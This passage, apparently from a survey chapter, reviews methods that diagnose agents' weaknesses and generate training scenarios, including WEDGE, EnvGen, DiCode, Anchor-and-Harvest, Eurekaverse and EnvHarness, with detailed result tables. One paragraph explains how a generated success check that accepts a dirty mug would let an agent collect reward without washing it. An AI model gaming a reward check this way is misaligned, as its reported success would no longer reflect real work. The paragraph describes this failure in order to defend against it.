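| Uni-NaVid, HM3D | 69.2 | 67.1 | 69.0 | 71.4 | 73.4 |
| Gemini, ProcTHOR | 41.0 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 43.7 | 44.3 |
| Gemini, HM3D | 57.9 | 58.0 | 60.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |

WEDGE did best in every row. Round 1 is the fairer comparison with the controls, at least for Gemini, because Gemini's prompt included two worked examples in round 2 but only one in the controls.

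Uni-NaVid fell from 51.6% to 46.6% after training on random successes, so extra practice can make an agent worse. Uni-NaVid had learned to navigate in scanned buildings, and its original object-search data weren't available to mix in, so all its new practice came from an unfamiliar simulator. An agent that imitates its own successes also sees mostly houses it already finds easy, which may have contributed to the drop. Because this control got worse, WEDGE beat it by 7.9 points in round 1 but improved on the original agent by only 2.9 points.

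Even training in houses that matched the diagnosis didn't always help Uni-NaVid. WEDGE drew its runs from both existing and newly generated houses. Agents trained on only one kind reached 49.2% and 51.3%, both below the original agent's 51.6%, and only the mixture beat it. The existing houses supplied 1,630 of the successful runs and the new ones 850, so the mixture's advantage may come partly from having more data.

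The improvement in HM3D is more surprising, because Uni-NaVid was originally trained in those buildings and practised only in ProcTHOR afterwards. Its success rate in HM3D still rose from 69.2% to 73.4%, but its routes did not get more efficient. The usual measure of efficiency, as *ReMemNav* (2026) defines it, scores each success as the length of the shortest route divided by the distance the robot travelled, and each failure as 0. The average score barely changed, from 28.5% to 28.6%, so the additional successes came with detours.

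The original agent's score also differs between studies. *Uni-NaVid* reports a success rate of 73.7% in HM3D, slightly above the agent's score after both rounds of WEDGE. The test sets may differ, since one version of HM3D has 2,000 test runs and another has 1,000, and Zhang and colleagues used 1,000. The gain is therefore measured within one study and doesn't set a new record for the agent.

Of the 4,215 placements of the target that matched DD-PPO's diagnosed weakness, 668 passed the filter for medium difficulty. Training on those 668 gave a success rate of 85.4%, compared with 84.4% for training on all 4,215. In a separate comparison with Uni-NaVid, raising the share of the hardest houses from about 12% to 25% lowered success in ProcTHOR from 49.0% to 47.2%.

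Neither the main results nor the appendix includes error bars or variation across training seeds, the random numbers that make one training run differ from the next. The number of test runs gives a minimum for the uncertainty. With 1,550 test runs for each version of DD-PPO, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about 1.3 points if the samples are independent, so a rise of 3.5 points probably isn't due only to chance in the choice of houses. Gemini had only 300 test runs in each simulator, so the standard error is about 4 points, which is larger than its gain in ProcTHOR. Testing all versions in the same houses would reduce these standard errors somewhat, while differences between training seeds would add to them.

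### Whether the diagnosis deserves the credit

Unlike the controls, WEDGE's houses contained the diagnosed weakness and had been filtered for medium difficulty. The hard houses for DD-PPO, by contrast, were those that gave it the fewest successes to learn from. A control that chose houses of medium difficulty without regard to any weakness would separate the effects of these two differences, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one. The closest evidence is the 84.4% from the unfiltered placements, which suggests that the diagnosis helps even without the filter, but that set was six times as large as the controls'.

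The gains also occurred where we would expect if the diagnosis were correct. Gemini's success rate rose by 7 points in houses with long blind routes and hardly at all in the others. DD-PPO improved most on small objects that are hard to see, such as bowls and alarm clocks. But an agent has the most room to improve where it fails most often, so any general improvement could produce a similar pattern.

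The success gap is a correlation, so the quantity that predicts failure may not cause it. In the example with the mug, moving the start from the hall to the bedroom raised the blind share of the route from 0.4 to 0.8, but it also tripled the length of the route and added rooms to cross. A robot that searches badly when it can't see its target would do worse from the bedroom, and so would a robot that loses its way on any long route. Uni-NaVid's results fit both explanations, because the number of rooms on the route also predicted its failures, with a gap of 34.8 points. This ambiguity may not matter much for training, because a house with a long blind route gives practice in both skills, but it matters to a tester who wants to explain the failure or predict it in a different building.

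Finding the cause of a failure requires changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms and hands. It keeps the policy and task the same and varies only an object's position, orientation or size to find the point at which success collapses. It then tests whether learned simulators reproduce that collapse, which they mostly understate. *Error-Driven Scene Editing for 3D Grounding in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to models that locate objects in a scene from a description. If a model can't find "the brown couch against the wall", the program tests it separately on "the brown couch" and "the couch against the wall". If the colour is the problem, the program replaces a nearby couch with a copy of the right one in a different colour, so that only colour distinguishes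 the two. People who checked 200 of these diagnoses agreed with 85% of them. WEDGE could run a similar test by comparing routes of equal length that differ only in how soon the target comes into view.

Low success can also reflect a hard task rather than a weakness in the policy. A long blind route is harder for any robot that doesn't know where the mug is, however well it searches. This may be why Uni-NaVid and Gemini, two very different agents, have nearly identical gaps. Regret would account for this difficulty, but the success gap doesn't, because it compares the policy only with itself. Running a second agent through the same houses would show which difficulties the two share.

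The evidence on reinforcement learning comes from one agent, which gained about 3 points on one task. Uni-NaVid learned by imitation and Gemini from its prompt, so their results show that the diagnosis is useful beyond reinforcement learning but give little evidence of how a reinforcement-learning agent would respond.

### When the weakness changes

After the first round, DD-PPO and Uni-NaVid kept the same main weakness, but Gemini began to fail most in large houses where the target was in a small room. Gemini's second worked example came from such a house.

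*DeliveryGym* (2026) compared a fresh diagnosis with continued practice on the old one, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. It trained a simulated delivery agent, focusing on traffic violations, blocked routes or competing orders depending on how well the agent was handling each. After 100 updates, the agent earned 10% more when its weaknesses were measured repeatedly during training than when they were measured only at the start, and 14% more than when the targets were random. In this comparison, an outdated diagnosis was only about 4% better than a random one.

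### What the measurements leave out

WEDGE can only find weaknesses that its measurements can express. If the robot fails because it mistakes a glass door for an opening, no formula built from room sizes and route lengths will identify the cause, although WEDGE may wrongly attribute the failures to another feature that happens to correlate with glass doors.

Free-form descriptions avoid this limit. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) used one model to explain each recorded failure in words and another to group the explanations. For a robot that navigates offices, the groups included glass doors, blank walls and thin protruding objects. Other researchers had already identified some of these causes by hand, but the models received no list of them. After the team collected extra demonstrations in places with these features,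 the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same amount of data from all over the building reduced it only to 34%.

The explanations are less reliable than code. On a set of kitchen tasks, they matched experts' explanations in 76% of simulated failures and 57% of failures by a real robot. The model was also given no successful runs, so it couldn't determine whether the robot passes most blank walls without trouble. WEDGE addresses this problem by comparing successes with failures. A system could combine the two approaches, using words to propose a weakness and measurements to test it.

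Video can also show progress that a summary leaves out. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, trained teams of agents to fight battles in StarCraft, with a model choosing each next battle. One team lost every match, but the recording showed it gaining a clear advantage in numbers and then losing to the last enemy. The model kept the team on the same battle, and its win rate rose to about 80%. Teams were later trained further on three unfamiliar maps. Those whose model had watched video won 84%, 76% and 53% of matches there, while those whose model had seen only the win rate and a list of earlier battles won 0%, 21% and 51%. These are averages over five training runs, and the difference on the third map is well within the margin of error.

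*Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) also uses a picture but skips the testing. A language model receives a floor plan with the robot's path drawn on it and lists concerns, such as passing too close to the furniture, even if the robot reached its target. WEDGE would count that run as a success. The model then moves one piece of furniture at a time to make the apartment harder, and receives a new picture after each move. If a move would cause a collision, the program stops the object at the last free spot along its path. The model sometimes misjudged the effect of its moves, so the researchers also tried asking it to compare each new picture with what it had intended.

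The diagnosis is based on a single run. Yeo and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and show one altered apartment, with narrower passages. They didn't retrain an agent or compare the method with any other, so it is unknown whether the robot would fail in the narrower passages or learn from them.

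## Generating scenarios as simulator settings and as program code

A diagnosis such as "the robot fails when it travels a long way before the mug comes into view" still has to be turned into specific scenarios. In WEDGE, ordinary procedures did this by moving the mug or the starting point. In other systems, the language model generates the scenarios itself, as either simulator settings or program code.

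In the simpler form, a scenario is a list of settings. Programmers decide in advance what can vary, and the language model picks the values, such as a kitchen with closed doors and a lot of clutter. In the other form, the model writes a function that builds the house. The function can contain conditions and loops, for example to find the tallest object on the counter and put the mug behind it. Code can express many more situations than settings, which only combine options that a programmer has provided. However, code may crash, while settings nearly always load.

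### Filling in a template

Zala, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried simulator settings first, in *EnvGen*, using Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements for the agent to unlock. Collecting wood takes a few steps, but making an iron pickaxe requires a table, a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe, a furnace, coal and iron. An agent that seldom makes a stone pickaxe has almost no chance to practise the later steps.

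In EnvGen, a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) receives a description of the game, the list of achievements, some of the game's rules and a blank template. The model fills in the type of terrain, how common coal, iron, diamonds and trees are, and what the agent carries at the start, which can include up to nine pieces of wood or a stone pickaxe. Each request produces four sets of settings, each with a stated purpose.

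In each cycle, the agent trains for 120,000 steps in the four generated worlds, then for another 120,000 in the original game to keep it from adapting too closely to the generated ones. A test in the original game then measures its success rate for each achievement. The language model receives these rates, for example "collect coal: 38% ± 6%", and fills in four new templates. In one run, the agent was bad at collecting coal, so the model produced a world for practising that. In the next cycle, the agent was weak at making a stone pickaxe, so the model produced a world where this was easier. After four cycles, the agent trains for another million steps in the original game, which brings the total to 1.96 million.

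The standard score for Crafter is a kind of geometric mean. If sᵢ is the success rate for achievement i in per cent, then

score = exp[ (1/22) Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ) ] − 1

This formula gives extra weight to progress on rare achievements. Raising one achievement's success rate from 1% to 5% adds as much to the score as raising another's from 20% to 62%, because both changes triple 1 + sᵢ.

Zala and colleagues compared several ways of using the first 0.96 million steps. Every agent then trained for a million steps in the original game, and only those steps counted towards its results.

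| First 0.96 million steps | Score (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original game only | 26.4 | 12.1 |
| Generated worlds, never updated | 29.9 | 12.6 |
| Generated worlds, from easy to hard | 26.8 | 12.7 |
| Generated worlds, hardest ones only | 26.8 | 12.2 |
| EnvGen, updated for weak skills | 32.2 | 12.6 |

EnvGen scored 5.8 points more than an equal amount of extra training in the original game. Training in generated worlds that never changed accounts for 3.5 of those points, and feedback about the agent's weaknesses accounts for the other 2.3. The average reward, which gives rare achievements less weight than the score does, was 12.6 with and without feedback, so EnvGen's advantage over the unchanging worlds came from rare achievements.

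Part of the gain came from the language model's knowledge of what the settings mean. When Zala and colleagues replaced names such as "coal_rarity" with "parameter2", the score fell from 32.2% to 28.5%, below the score for worlds that were never updated but had meaningful names. The choice of language model mattered even more. In a test without feedback, worlds from GPT-3.5 Turbo led to a score of 21.5%, compared with 26.4% from playing the original game for longer, so a weak generator can waste training time. Both models tested are now old, and the test doesn't show how much a current one would add.

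More frequent feedback did not help. Eight cycles gave 32.1% and forty gave 30.8%. The four calls to the language model cost less than a dollar in total, whereas an agent that used GPT-4 to choose its action at every step cost about $270 per episode and scored 27.3%. In Heist, a maze game with coloured locks, a single round of generated worlds raised the success rate from 25.9% to 37.7%, although results varied a lot between runs.

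### Why the hardest worlds taught so little

The adversarial curriculum in the table used the language model to generate 16 random worlds, measured an agent's score in each, and trained the agent on the four with the lowest scores. It repeated this four times with new worlds. The resulting 26.8% is barely higher than the 26.4% for an agent that never saw a generated world.

Some of the lowest-scoring worlds may be barren, with rare iron, few trees and an empty inventory, and an agent learns as little there as the robot does when its mug is in a sealed room. EnvGen finds the skill that the agent fails at and makes it easier to practise, for instance by giving the agent the tools that the skill requires, which is nearly the opposite of choosing the hardest worlds.

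But the easy-to-hard curriculum, which didn't concentrate on the hardest worlds, also scored 26.8%. Both curricula ranked random worlds by a single overall score, which doesn't indicate which skill a world would improve. That may have hurt them more than difficulty did. The result is weak evidence against ACCEL, which inspired the adversarial curriculum, because ACCEL ranks scenarios by estimated regret rather than by low scores.

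### From a parent scenario to a program

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), the language model writes programs instead. The system, DiCode, trains agents for Craftax, a game similar to Crafter but larger, with 67 achievements and eight floors below the surface. Each achievement is worth between 1 and 8 points, and a perfect game would score 226.

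DiCode keeps an archive of scenario programs with the agent's latest success rate in each. The archive begins with four programs written by hand, which train the agent to collect coal, defeat a zombie, make a wooden pickaxe, and eat, drink and sleep. Each new program goes through the following steps.

1. **Choosing a parent.** DiCode looks for a scenario that the agent completes at least half the time, but whose existing variants, if there are any, it completes less than a quarter of the time. The agent has mastered something there but hasn't managed the next step. Among these candidates, DiCode samples in proportion to learnability. Once the agent's success in any variant reaches 25%, the parent drops out, so the search doesn't keep returning to one productive branch.

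2. **Writing a description.** The language model, Qwen3-235B, reads the parent's description, the agent's success rates in the parent and in the full game, and a long account of the game's rules. It then describes a new scenario in words, with exact quantities and positions. The prompt asks for one main change at a time. After a success this might be one new requirement, and after a failure it might be a little more help. The prompt also directs the model towards scenarios that would improve the agent's play in the full game, even if success in the scenario itself stays modest.

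3. **Writing the program.** A second call to the model turns the description into Python, with similar programs as examples. The code builds the world, places creatures and resources, and gives the agent its starting equipment. It also lists the achievements that count as success.

4. **Checking that it runs.** The agent plays each program briefly, and DiCode discards those that fail to compile or crash. About 60% pass. DiCode requests 12 programs for every 10 places, and archived scenarios fill whatever remains empty. Asking the model to repair broken code cost more computing than it was worth. The check establishes only that a program runs, not that the agent could succeed in it.

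5. **Mixing the training.** A fifth of the simulated games always use the full version of Craftax. In every second round, new scenarios take up 53% of the games and archived ones 27%. In the other rounds, archived scenarios take up the entire remaining 80%. The results go back into the archive and into the next prompts.

A program can place three cows at random, four to eight tiles from the agent, so every attempt has a different layout. One program therefore defines a family of scenarios, and the agent's success rate on it is an average over that family.

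In one branch of the curriculum, an early program trained the agent to make iron armour in a world with workstations and plenty of resources nearby. After the agent did well, the model wrote a variant that removed the workstations and extra resources and lengthened the list of goals. A later program added more monsters, and another required the agent to descend to the second floor. The average success rate in the training scenarios stayed near 50% even as they grew harder.

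### The bonus for doing the intended task

Even if a generated scenario contains the right challenge, the agent may ignore it and not learn to handle it. Suppose a program puts the agent near a gnome warrior. Defeating the warrior earns 3 points, but the agent can safely earn 1 point each for collecting wood, eating and drinking. A policy that learns to maximise its return may collect the easy points and leave the warrior alone.

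This also makes the feedback ambiguous. The success rate falls to zero whether the warrior is too strong or the agent never approaches it, so the language model may make the fight easier when the agent isn't even reaching the warrior.

DiCode therefore ends the attempt as soon as the agent reaches the scenario's goal, and pays a bonus:

bonus = max(d, 2R)

R is the agent's average return in the full game during the previous round, and d is a fixed minimum. If the agent averages 20 points in the full game, it gets a bonus of 40 for completing a scenario's goal. The bonus grows with the agent's ability because a fixed bonus would become a weaker incentive as the agent learned to collect more of the ordinary rewards. The agent also receives a list of target achievements, and it gets no reward for those implied by its starting equipment.

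The reasoning is convincing, but the bonus's share of the improvement is unknown. The researchers ran ablations that removed or replaced one part of the system at a time, and none of them left out the bonus.

### What DiCode's agents learned

After 2 billion steps, DiCode's agents earned an average return of 48.55 in 1,024 unfamiliar worlds, compared with 41.59 for the strongest competing method. Both figures are averages over eight training runs.

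The largest differences were in skills that let the agent survive longer. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15% for the best rival, and entered the Gnomish Mines, the second floor down, in 32% compared with 9%. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of games and a gnome archer in 11%, while no rival defeated either. The return of 48.55 is still only about a fifth of the maximum.

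The strongest baseline was ordinary training with no curriculum. Prioritized Level Replay and Sampling for Learnability did no better, but they could vary only the random seed, which determines the layout of terrain, water and lava. DiCode could also change the agent's equipment, its starting floor, the creatures around it and some of the rules. The main result from Mitsides and colleagues therefore doesn't show how much of DiCode's advantage came from using a language model and how much from having more settings to change.

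The ablations help to separate them. The full system and ordinary training each had eight runs, and the other versions had five.

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
| Parents chosen at random | 46.44 |
| 80-billion-parameter language model | 45.88 |
| 30-billion-parameter language model | 44.38 |
| Language model chooses goals only | 42.82 |
| Ordinary training | 41.59 |
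| No information about the agent (open loop) | 41.12 |

In the open-loop version of DiCode, the language model could write any program the interface allowed, but it had no information about the parent scenario or the agent's results. Agents trained this way did no better than agents with ordinary training, so the freedom to write code did not help by itself. In the goals-only version, the model had information about the agent's performance but couldn't change the starting state or the rules, and most of the improvement disappeared.

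Without feedback, EnvGen did better than DiCode, keeping more than half of its full gain. EnvGen's agents spent their last million steps in the original game, while DiCode's agents train mostly in generated scenarios until the end. Craftax also has a much longer chain of skills, which makes it harder to guess from the rules alone what an agent needs next.

Choosing parents at random lowered return by only about two points, but it almost eliminated the combat skills. Success against the gnome warrior fell from 14.7% to 0.6%, and success against the archer fell from 11.2% to 0.1%.

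### The same game without a language model

Comparison with a curriculum that has the same options but no language model would better test what the model adds. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents such a curriculum for Craftax. It keeps the learning agent from DiCode and replaces the language model with handwritten rules.

The program starts from a list of 147 practice tasks, each aimed at one achievement. At the end of every training session, it records the agent's progress in each simulated game, including the floor, kills, materials and tools. Later it places the agent in a newly generated world with the same progress. For example, if the agent once reached the first floor down with a stone sword and five of the eight kills it needs to descend, it can practise the descent from there without repeating the earlier steps. The "harvest" in the name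 refers to recording and reusing this progress, and the "anchor" is the share of training, nominally a fifth, that stays in the ordinary game.

Each session uses up to 15 tasks, starting with those the agent has never tried. The program chooses the rest partly by how long ago the agent last practised them and partly by a score. For most tasks, this score is learnability multiplied by the value of the achievements the task leads to. For some tasks, the program also weakens the monsters and slows hunger at first. It gradually restores the normal rules once the agent succeeds about 85% of the time, and makes the task easier again if success drops below 40%. Like DiCode, it gives the agent a bonus for reaching the goal.

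The two studies are similar enough to compare. Their training budgets differ by less than 0.3%, and both tested agents in 1,024 unfamiliar worlds under the normal rules. Zhu and colleagues ran each agent ten times in every world but trained only three agents per method, while Mitsides and colleagues trained eight. Ordinary training gave almost the same return in both studies, which suggests the difference in test procedures matters little.

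| | DiCode | Anchor-and-Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 2.000 billion | 2.005 billion |
| Training runs | 8 | 3 |
| Return from ordinary training | 41.59 | 41.91 |
| Return from the curriculum | 48.55 | 46.70 |
| Entered the Gnomish Mines | 32% | 26% |
| Defeated a gnome warrior | 15% | 20% |
| Defeated a gnome archer | 11% | 14% |

The handwritten curriculum achieved about 70% of DiCode's improvement over ordinary training. It also taught the combat skills that had seemed to require a language model.

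DiCode's lead of 1.85 points is probably real. DiCode's uncertainty is reported as a standard error and Anchor-and-Harvest's as a standard deviation across runs. Expressed as standard errors, they are 0.49 and 0.33, so the lead is about three times its own standard error. Software differences could shift the lead slightly, since two agents scored 0.2 to 0.3 points higher in a newer version of Craftax. A collaborator of Zhu and colleagues also repeated DiCode with three training runs and got 48.77. Anchor-and-Harvest got 46.75 on what the collaborator reported to be the same worlds, with one attempt in each. That gap of 2 points agrees with the published one, but three runs of each method are too few to rule out chance.

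The combat figures are much less certain than the returns. Zhu and colleagues trained a second group of three agents with identical code, and these agents had a similar average return of 46.08 but defeated a gnome warrior in 0%, 25% and 2% of games. The three repeated DiCode runs gave 0.1%, 37% and 27%. Whether an agent learns to fight gnomes seems to depend heavily on luck during training, so the table's 20% and 15% don't show that either method teaches combat better.

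It isn't clear which handwritten rules produced the gain. Keeping each task's difficulty fixed gave a return of 46.10, and removing the harvested progress gave 46.42. Doing both gave 45.14, with individual runs between 42.7 and 48.2. Even the weakest version stayed above the average for ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues didn't try choosing tasks at random from the same list, so a simpler curriculum might do as well.

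Both Anchor-and-Harvest and DiCode depend on expert knowledge. For Anchor-and-Harvest, people had to specify which achievements require which others, how recipes work and which floors lead where, and all of this would have to change for another game. For DiCode, they had to write the programming interface, the description of the rules in the prompt and four starting scenarios. Because DiCode uses a language model, its users did not have to write the task list or decide the order of the tasks. This would help most in an unfamiliar environment, but both studies tested their methods only in Craftax.

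### Rules around the generator

Before building their own curriculum, Zhu and colleagues tried to improve DiCode with a language model of only 14 billion parameters by adding rules that seemed sensible. One rule allowed an achievement to become a target only after the agent's success rate had reached 30% on each direct prerequisite. Another rejected scenarios that started the agent on a floor it hadn't yet learned to reach.

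In an early set of runs, the first rule prevented 27 of the 67 achievements from ever becoming targets, because the rate at which agents entered the Gnomish Mines never rose above 20%. The second rule kept practice near the surface. In one run with this rule, none of the 25 scenarios about gnome warriors started on the warriors' floor or deeper, compared with 32 of 33 without it.

The average return again did not show the damage. It was 44.6 with all the added rules and 44.5 without them, but agents trained with the rules defeated a gnome warrior in only 2% of games, compared with 17% for agents trained without them. Removing only the rule about floors restored this skill in all three runs and raised the average return to 46.6.

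That is slightly above the 45.88 that Mitsides and colleagues reported for a model more than five times as large. The comparison is between different studies, and the 14-billion-parameter results come from three runs each, so it doesn't overturn the finding that larger models wrote better curricula under fixed conditions. But it shows that a poor rule about what the agent may practise can hurt performance as much as using a smaller model.

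A single return also doesn't show how long training took. All these methods trained for about 2 billion steps, but the time per step differed. On the same type of hardware, DiCode needed 32 hours and ordinary training needed 9. Waiting for the language model took less than 2 of those 32 hours. Recompiling the simulator as new programs arrived took over 14, a delay that a method with unchanging code avoids.

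An ordinary agent might improve if it spent the spare time training. Zhu and colleagues cite a return of about 46.6 for an ordinary agent after 4 billion steps, which would take roughly 18 hours at the speed measured for DiCode's study. Different software may have affected that figure. Still, DiCode's advantage is clearest when simulated experience is limited, and it may be much smaller when the limit is computing time.

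### Terrain for a real robot

*Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses code to generate training scenarios, in this case for a physical four-legged robot that learns to cross obstacle courses. In its system, Eurekaverse, GPT-4o writes Python functions that set the ground height at every point and the positions of eight goals along the course. A simple check removes courses with impossible heights.

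Training lasts five rounds. In each round, eight policies train separately on different sets of courses, and then each attempts every course generated so far. The best-performing policy usually becomes the starting point for the next round. The language model receives the courses that this policy trained on, with statistics such as the policy's success rate, and writes variations of those courses.

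On 20 types of simulated obstacle that the language model had never seen, the final policy reached nearly two more goals on average than a policy trained on courses designed by people, and came close to a policy trained directly on the test obstacles. Asking for harder courses without reporting the robot's results worked at first, but the courses then became too hard for the robot and its performance declined. Training only on the final round's courses also did worse, because they were unsuitable for an untrained policy.

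The skills learned in simulation carried over to a real Unitree Go1. It jumped gaps of up to 75 cm, longer than its body, and climbed boxes more than 50 cm high, taller than it stands. It generally did better than the robot trained on human-designed courses. That robot damaged its hardware on a ramp, so the researchers stopped those trials. The procedure took about a day on eight graphics processors, and the calls to the language model cost $15. Liang and colleagues chose the best of several policies in every round, which may account for part of the improvement.

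### Choosing between settings and code

None of these studies directly compares simulator settings with program code using the same language model and game. EnvGen and DiCode use different games, language models and learning agents, so we can't tell from their scores which form is better.

Settings are clearly more reliable than programs. Zala and colleagues examined all 109 sets of settings from their experiments and found that the simulator could handle every one, while about 40% of DiCode's programs failed. However, crashes are easy to detect, and DiCode generated spare programs.

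Code and settings differ less in expressive power than they seem to. DiCode's programs can arrange a world in almost any way, but according to the prompt the game's logic is fixed, so the language model can't make zombies fly, for example. It can change the rules only through 12 numbers, such as the health of monsters or the number of kills that opens the way down. These numbers are effectively settings. Beyond what settings allow, code lets the model build a particular starting situation and vary it at random in a controlled way.

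A system may also write code yet adapt only a few settings. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) uses a coding agent to build realistic city scenes in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine. The agent needed more than a capable language model to do this. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.16 by itself and 0.45 with a set of ready-made tools. Checking and revising its scenes added 0.10, and saving successful procedures for reuse added 0.21.

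In the experiment with feedback, however, only path length and obstacle density changed in response to the learner, across eight preset levels. The learner was a language model that added written rules to its own prompt, so the experiment involved no reinforcement learning. It succeeded in 90% of test tasks after this adaptive practice, compared with 72% after practice at a fixed level and 50% with no practice. An ordinary program that moved to the next level after enough successes could have made the same decisions.

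The diagnosis is a good guide to which form is needed. If the robot fails on long routes, a setting for the distance between the start and the mug is enough, and code would only add ways to crash. If it fails when a half-open door hides the mug from the hall but not from the kitchen, the failure depends on the arrangement of several objects. The simulator is unlikely to have a setting for that arrangement, but a short program can construct it and vary the angle of the door.

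## Wrapping existing environments and training the generator

Writing a scenario as settings or code requires access to the simulator's internals. Language-model agents often work in environments that don't offer this access, such as a copy of a shopping website or a real software project with a bug to fix. These environments already exist, along with programs that check whether the agent succeeded, and rebuilding them for every suspected weakness would take a lot of work. One alternative is to leave the environment intact and change what passes between it and the agent. Another is to keep generating new tasks but also train the generator to get better at choosing tasks the agent can learn from.

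### Hiding the mug without changing the simulator

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) wraps a layer of code around an existing environment. Programs control most environments through two commands. "Reset" starts a new attempt, and "step" carries out an action and returns the next observation. The wrapper intercepts both commands, so it can change the task without changing the simulator.

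The main example comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. The agent must put a clean mug on the desk, and the mug is normally in plain view.

A component called a Stage changes the starting state by performing a few ordinary actions after the reset, before the agent takes over. For example, it takes the mug, opens a drawer, puts the mug inside and closes the drawer, so the agent has to search for it. A Stage can also make the task easier, for example by washing the mug. Because it uses only actions that the environment already allows, it can't leave the mug in mid-air, an error that WEDGE had to check for.

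A Contract changes the interaction at every step. It can block or rewrite an action, alter the environment's response, or hide part of the observation. One Contract for the mug task cuts each room description to two sentences, so the agent has to build up a full description over several steps. Another removes the command that takes the agent straight to a named place.

A Chain joins two tasks into one attempt. After placing the mug, the agent must heat a potato and put it on the countertop, and it succeeds only if it completes both. Since every component uses the same two commands, a designer can stack a Chain on a Contract on a Stage.

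### How EnvRigger chooses the changes

Huang and colleagues automate the design with EnvRigger. The agent first attempts a task five times. A language model reads the records and writes a diagnosis, for instance that the agent keeps repeating the same command. If the agent succeeded every time, the diagnosis is that the task is too easy to reveal a weakness. The model then writes a Stage, a Contract or both, and the agent attempts the modified task five more times. Based on these results, the model accepts, rejects or revises the change, with a limit of five rounds.

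The model's instructions warn repeatedly against impossible tasks. If most attempts run out of time, for example, the next version must loosen the restriction. The instructions also tell the model to judge a change by all five attempts together. EnvRigger doesn't write Chains, because it can't easily observe the internal states of two joined environments. The researchers tested Chains separately by pairing tasks at random.

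Wrappers are good at controlling difficulty. In a sample of 100 ALFWorld tasks, the agent solved most tasks either always or never, and its success rate was between 40% and 60% on only 6% of them. After EnvRigger modified the tasks to target that range, 80% fell within it. Tasks in this range have the highest learnability, and EnvRigger produced them without access to the simulator's code.

### What the original success check protects

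A language model that writes a new task usually has to write its success check as well. If the check for a mug-washing task accepts a dirty mug, the agent earns its reward without washing anything, and reinforcement learning will strengthen that behavior. EnvHarness still uses the human-built check from the original task to determine whether the agent succeeded. The designer can make the task harder or easier, but it can't lower the standard for success. Even a Chain only combines the results of two existing checks.

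But the original check doesn't guarantee that everything the agent experiences is realistic. In software tasks, one Contract returned a timeout whenever the agent ran the whole test suite. The agent learned to run only the relevant test file, which is a good habit in a large project. Another Contract made the standard testing command appear to be missing, and the agent learned to work around a fault that the real project didn't have. A workaround like this is useful only if the fault sometimes occurs in the target environment.

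### What agents gained from modified tasks

In the main experiments, the agent's weights stayed fixed. A language model read the agent's attempts at the modified tasks and condensed them into short written advice, which Huang and colleagues call skills. The agent then received relevant advice in its prompt while it attempted unmodified tasks that the procedure had not used. The table gives success rates in per cent.

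| Test tasks | No advice | Advice from original tasks | Advice from modified tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar combinations | 62.6 | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar combinations | 60.7 | 61.4 | 70.4 |
| WebArena (websites) | 38.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 47.7 | 49.9 | 52.6 |
| OfficeQA (office work) | 54.2 | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheets) | 46.4 | 45.9 | 49.2 |

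The largest gain over advice from original tasks, 9.0 points, came in ALFWorld tasks that combined objects and places in ways absent from training. This gain is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gains on WebArena, SWE-bench and OfficeQA are about as large as the variation between runs, so each is weak evidence alone. But all the differences are positive, and on SWE-bench the advantage was between 2.7 and 3.7 points for each of four language models. The agent in the table also needed 9.8% fewer steps per software task.

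The designer and the agent were the same language model, so the advice did not come from a more capable one. Both kinds of advice came from the same number of tasks. The experiments lack a control in which a program makes similar changes without a diagnosis, so they don't show whether targeting a weakness matters or whether almost any obstacle would help. The randomly paired Chains are the nearest substitute. Advice from them cut the number of steps from 55 to 42 but left the success rate just under 50%, which suggests that undiagnosed changes don't automatically raise success.

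Huang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on either the original or the modified tasks. On familiar combinations in ALFWorld, its success rate was 81.4% after training on the original tasks and 87.9% after training on the modified ones. On unfamiliar combinations, the rates were 89.6% and 88.8%. Written advice, by contrast, had helped most with unfamiliar combinations. On WebShop, a simulated shop, success rose from 66.0% with the original tasks to 67.4% with the modified ones. The researchers don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the case for using modified tasks in reinforcement learning is much weaker than the 6.5-point gain on familiar ALFWorld combinations suggests.

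The method also needs an environment it can reset. An agent using a real email account can't take back a sent message, and the objects around a physical robot don't return to their starting positions by themselves.

### An agent that plans its own next round

EnvRigger doesn't train its designer. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent being trained also does the design work, so the designer changes as the agent learns.

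Each of their puzzles puts several simulated robots on a grid with holes. A language model, Qwen3-4B, writes out a path for every robot. The robots must reach their goals without colliding or falling into a hole, and sometimes one has to wait for another to pass. An ordinary program generates the puzzles from 24 numbers, three for each of eight grid sizes:

- the share of training puzzles that have this size
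- the proportion of cells that are holes
- the proportion of puzzles in which a robot must wait

The first of three rounds uses random numbers. The model trains on 4,000 puzzles by reinforcement learning and then attempts a fixed validation set. A program counts its failures by grid size and by type, such as collisions, falls and unreadable answers. The newly trained copy of the model, known as a checkpoint, receives these counts and proposes numbers for the next round. A program corrects any numbers that break the rules, and training continues. The model therefore designs only the second and third rounds.

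All training puzzles had two robots, while the final test had three, four or five. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles for which the model wrote valid paths.

| | 3 robots | 4 robots | 5 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.83 | 3.43 | 1.44 |
| Trained with fixed random numbers | 40.42 | 26.67 | 15.11 |
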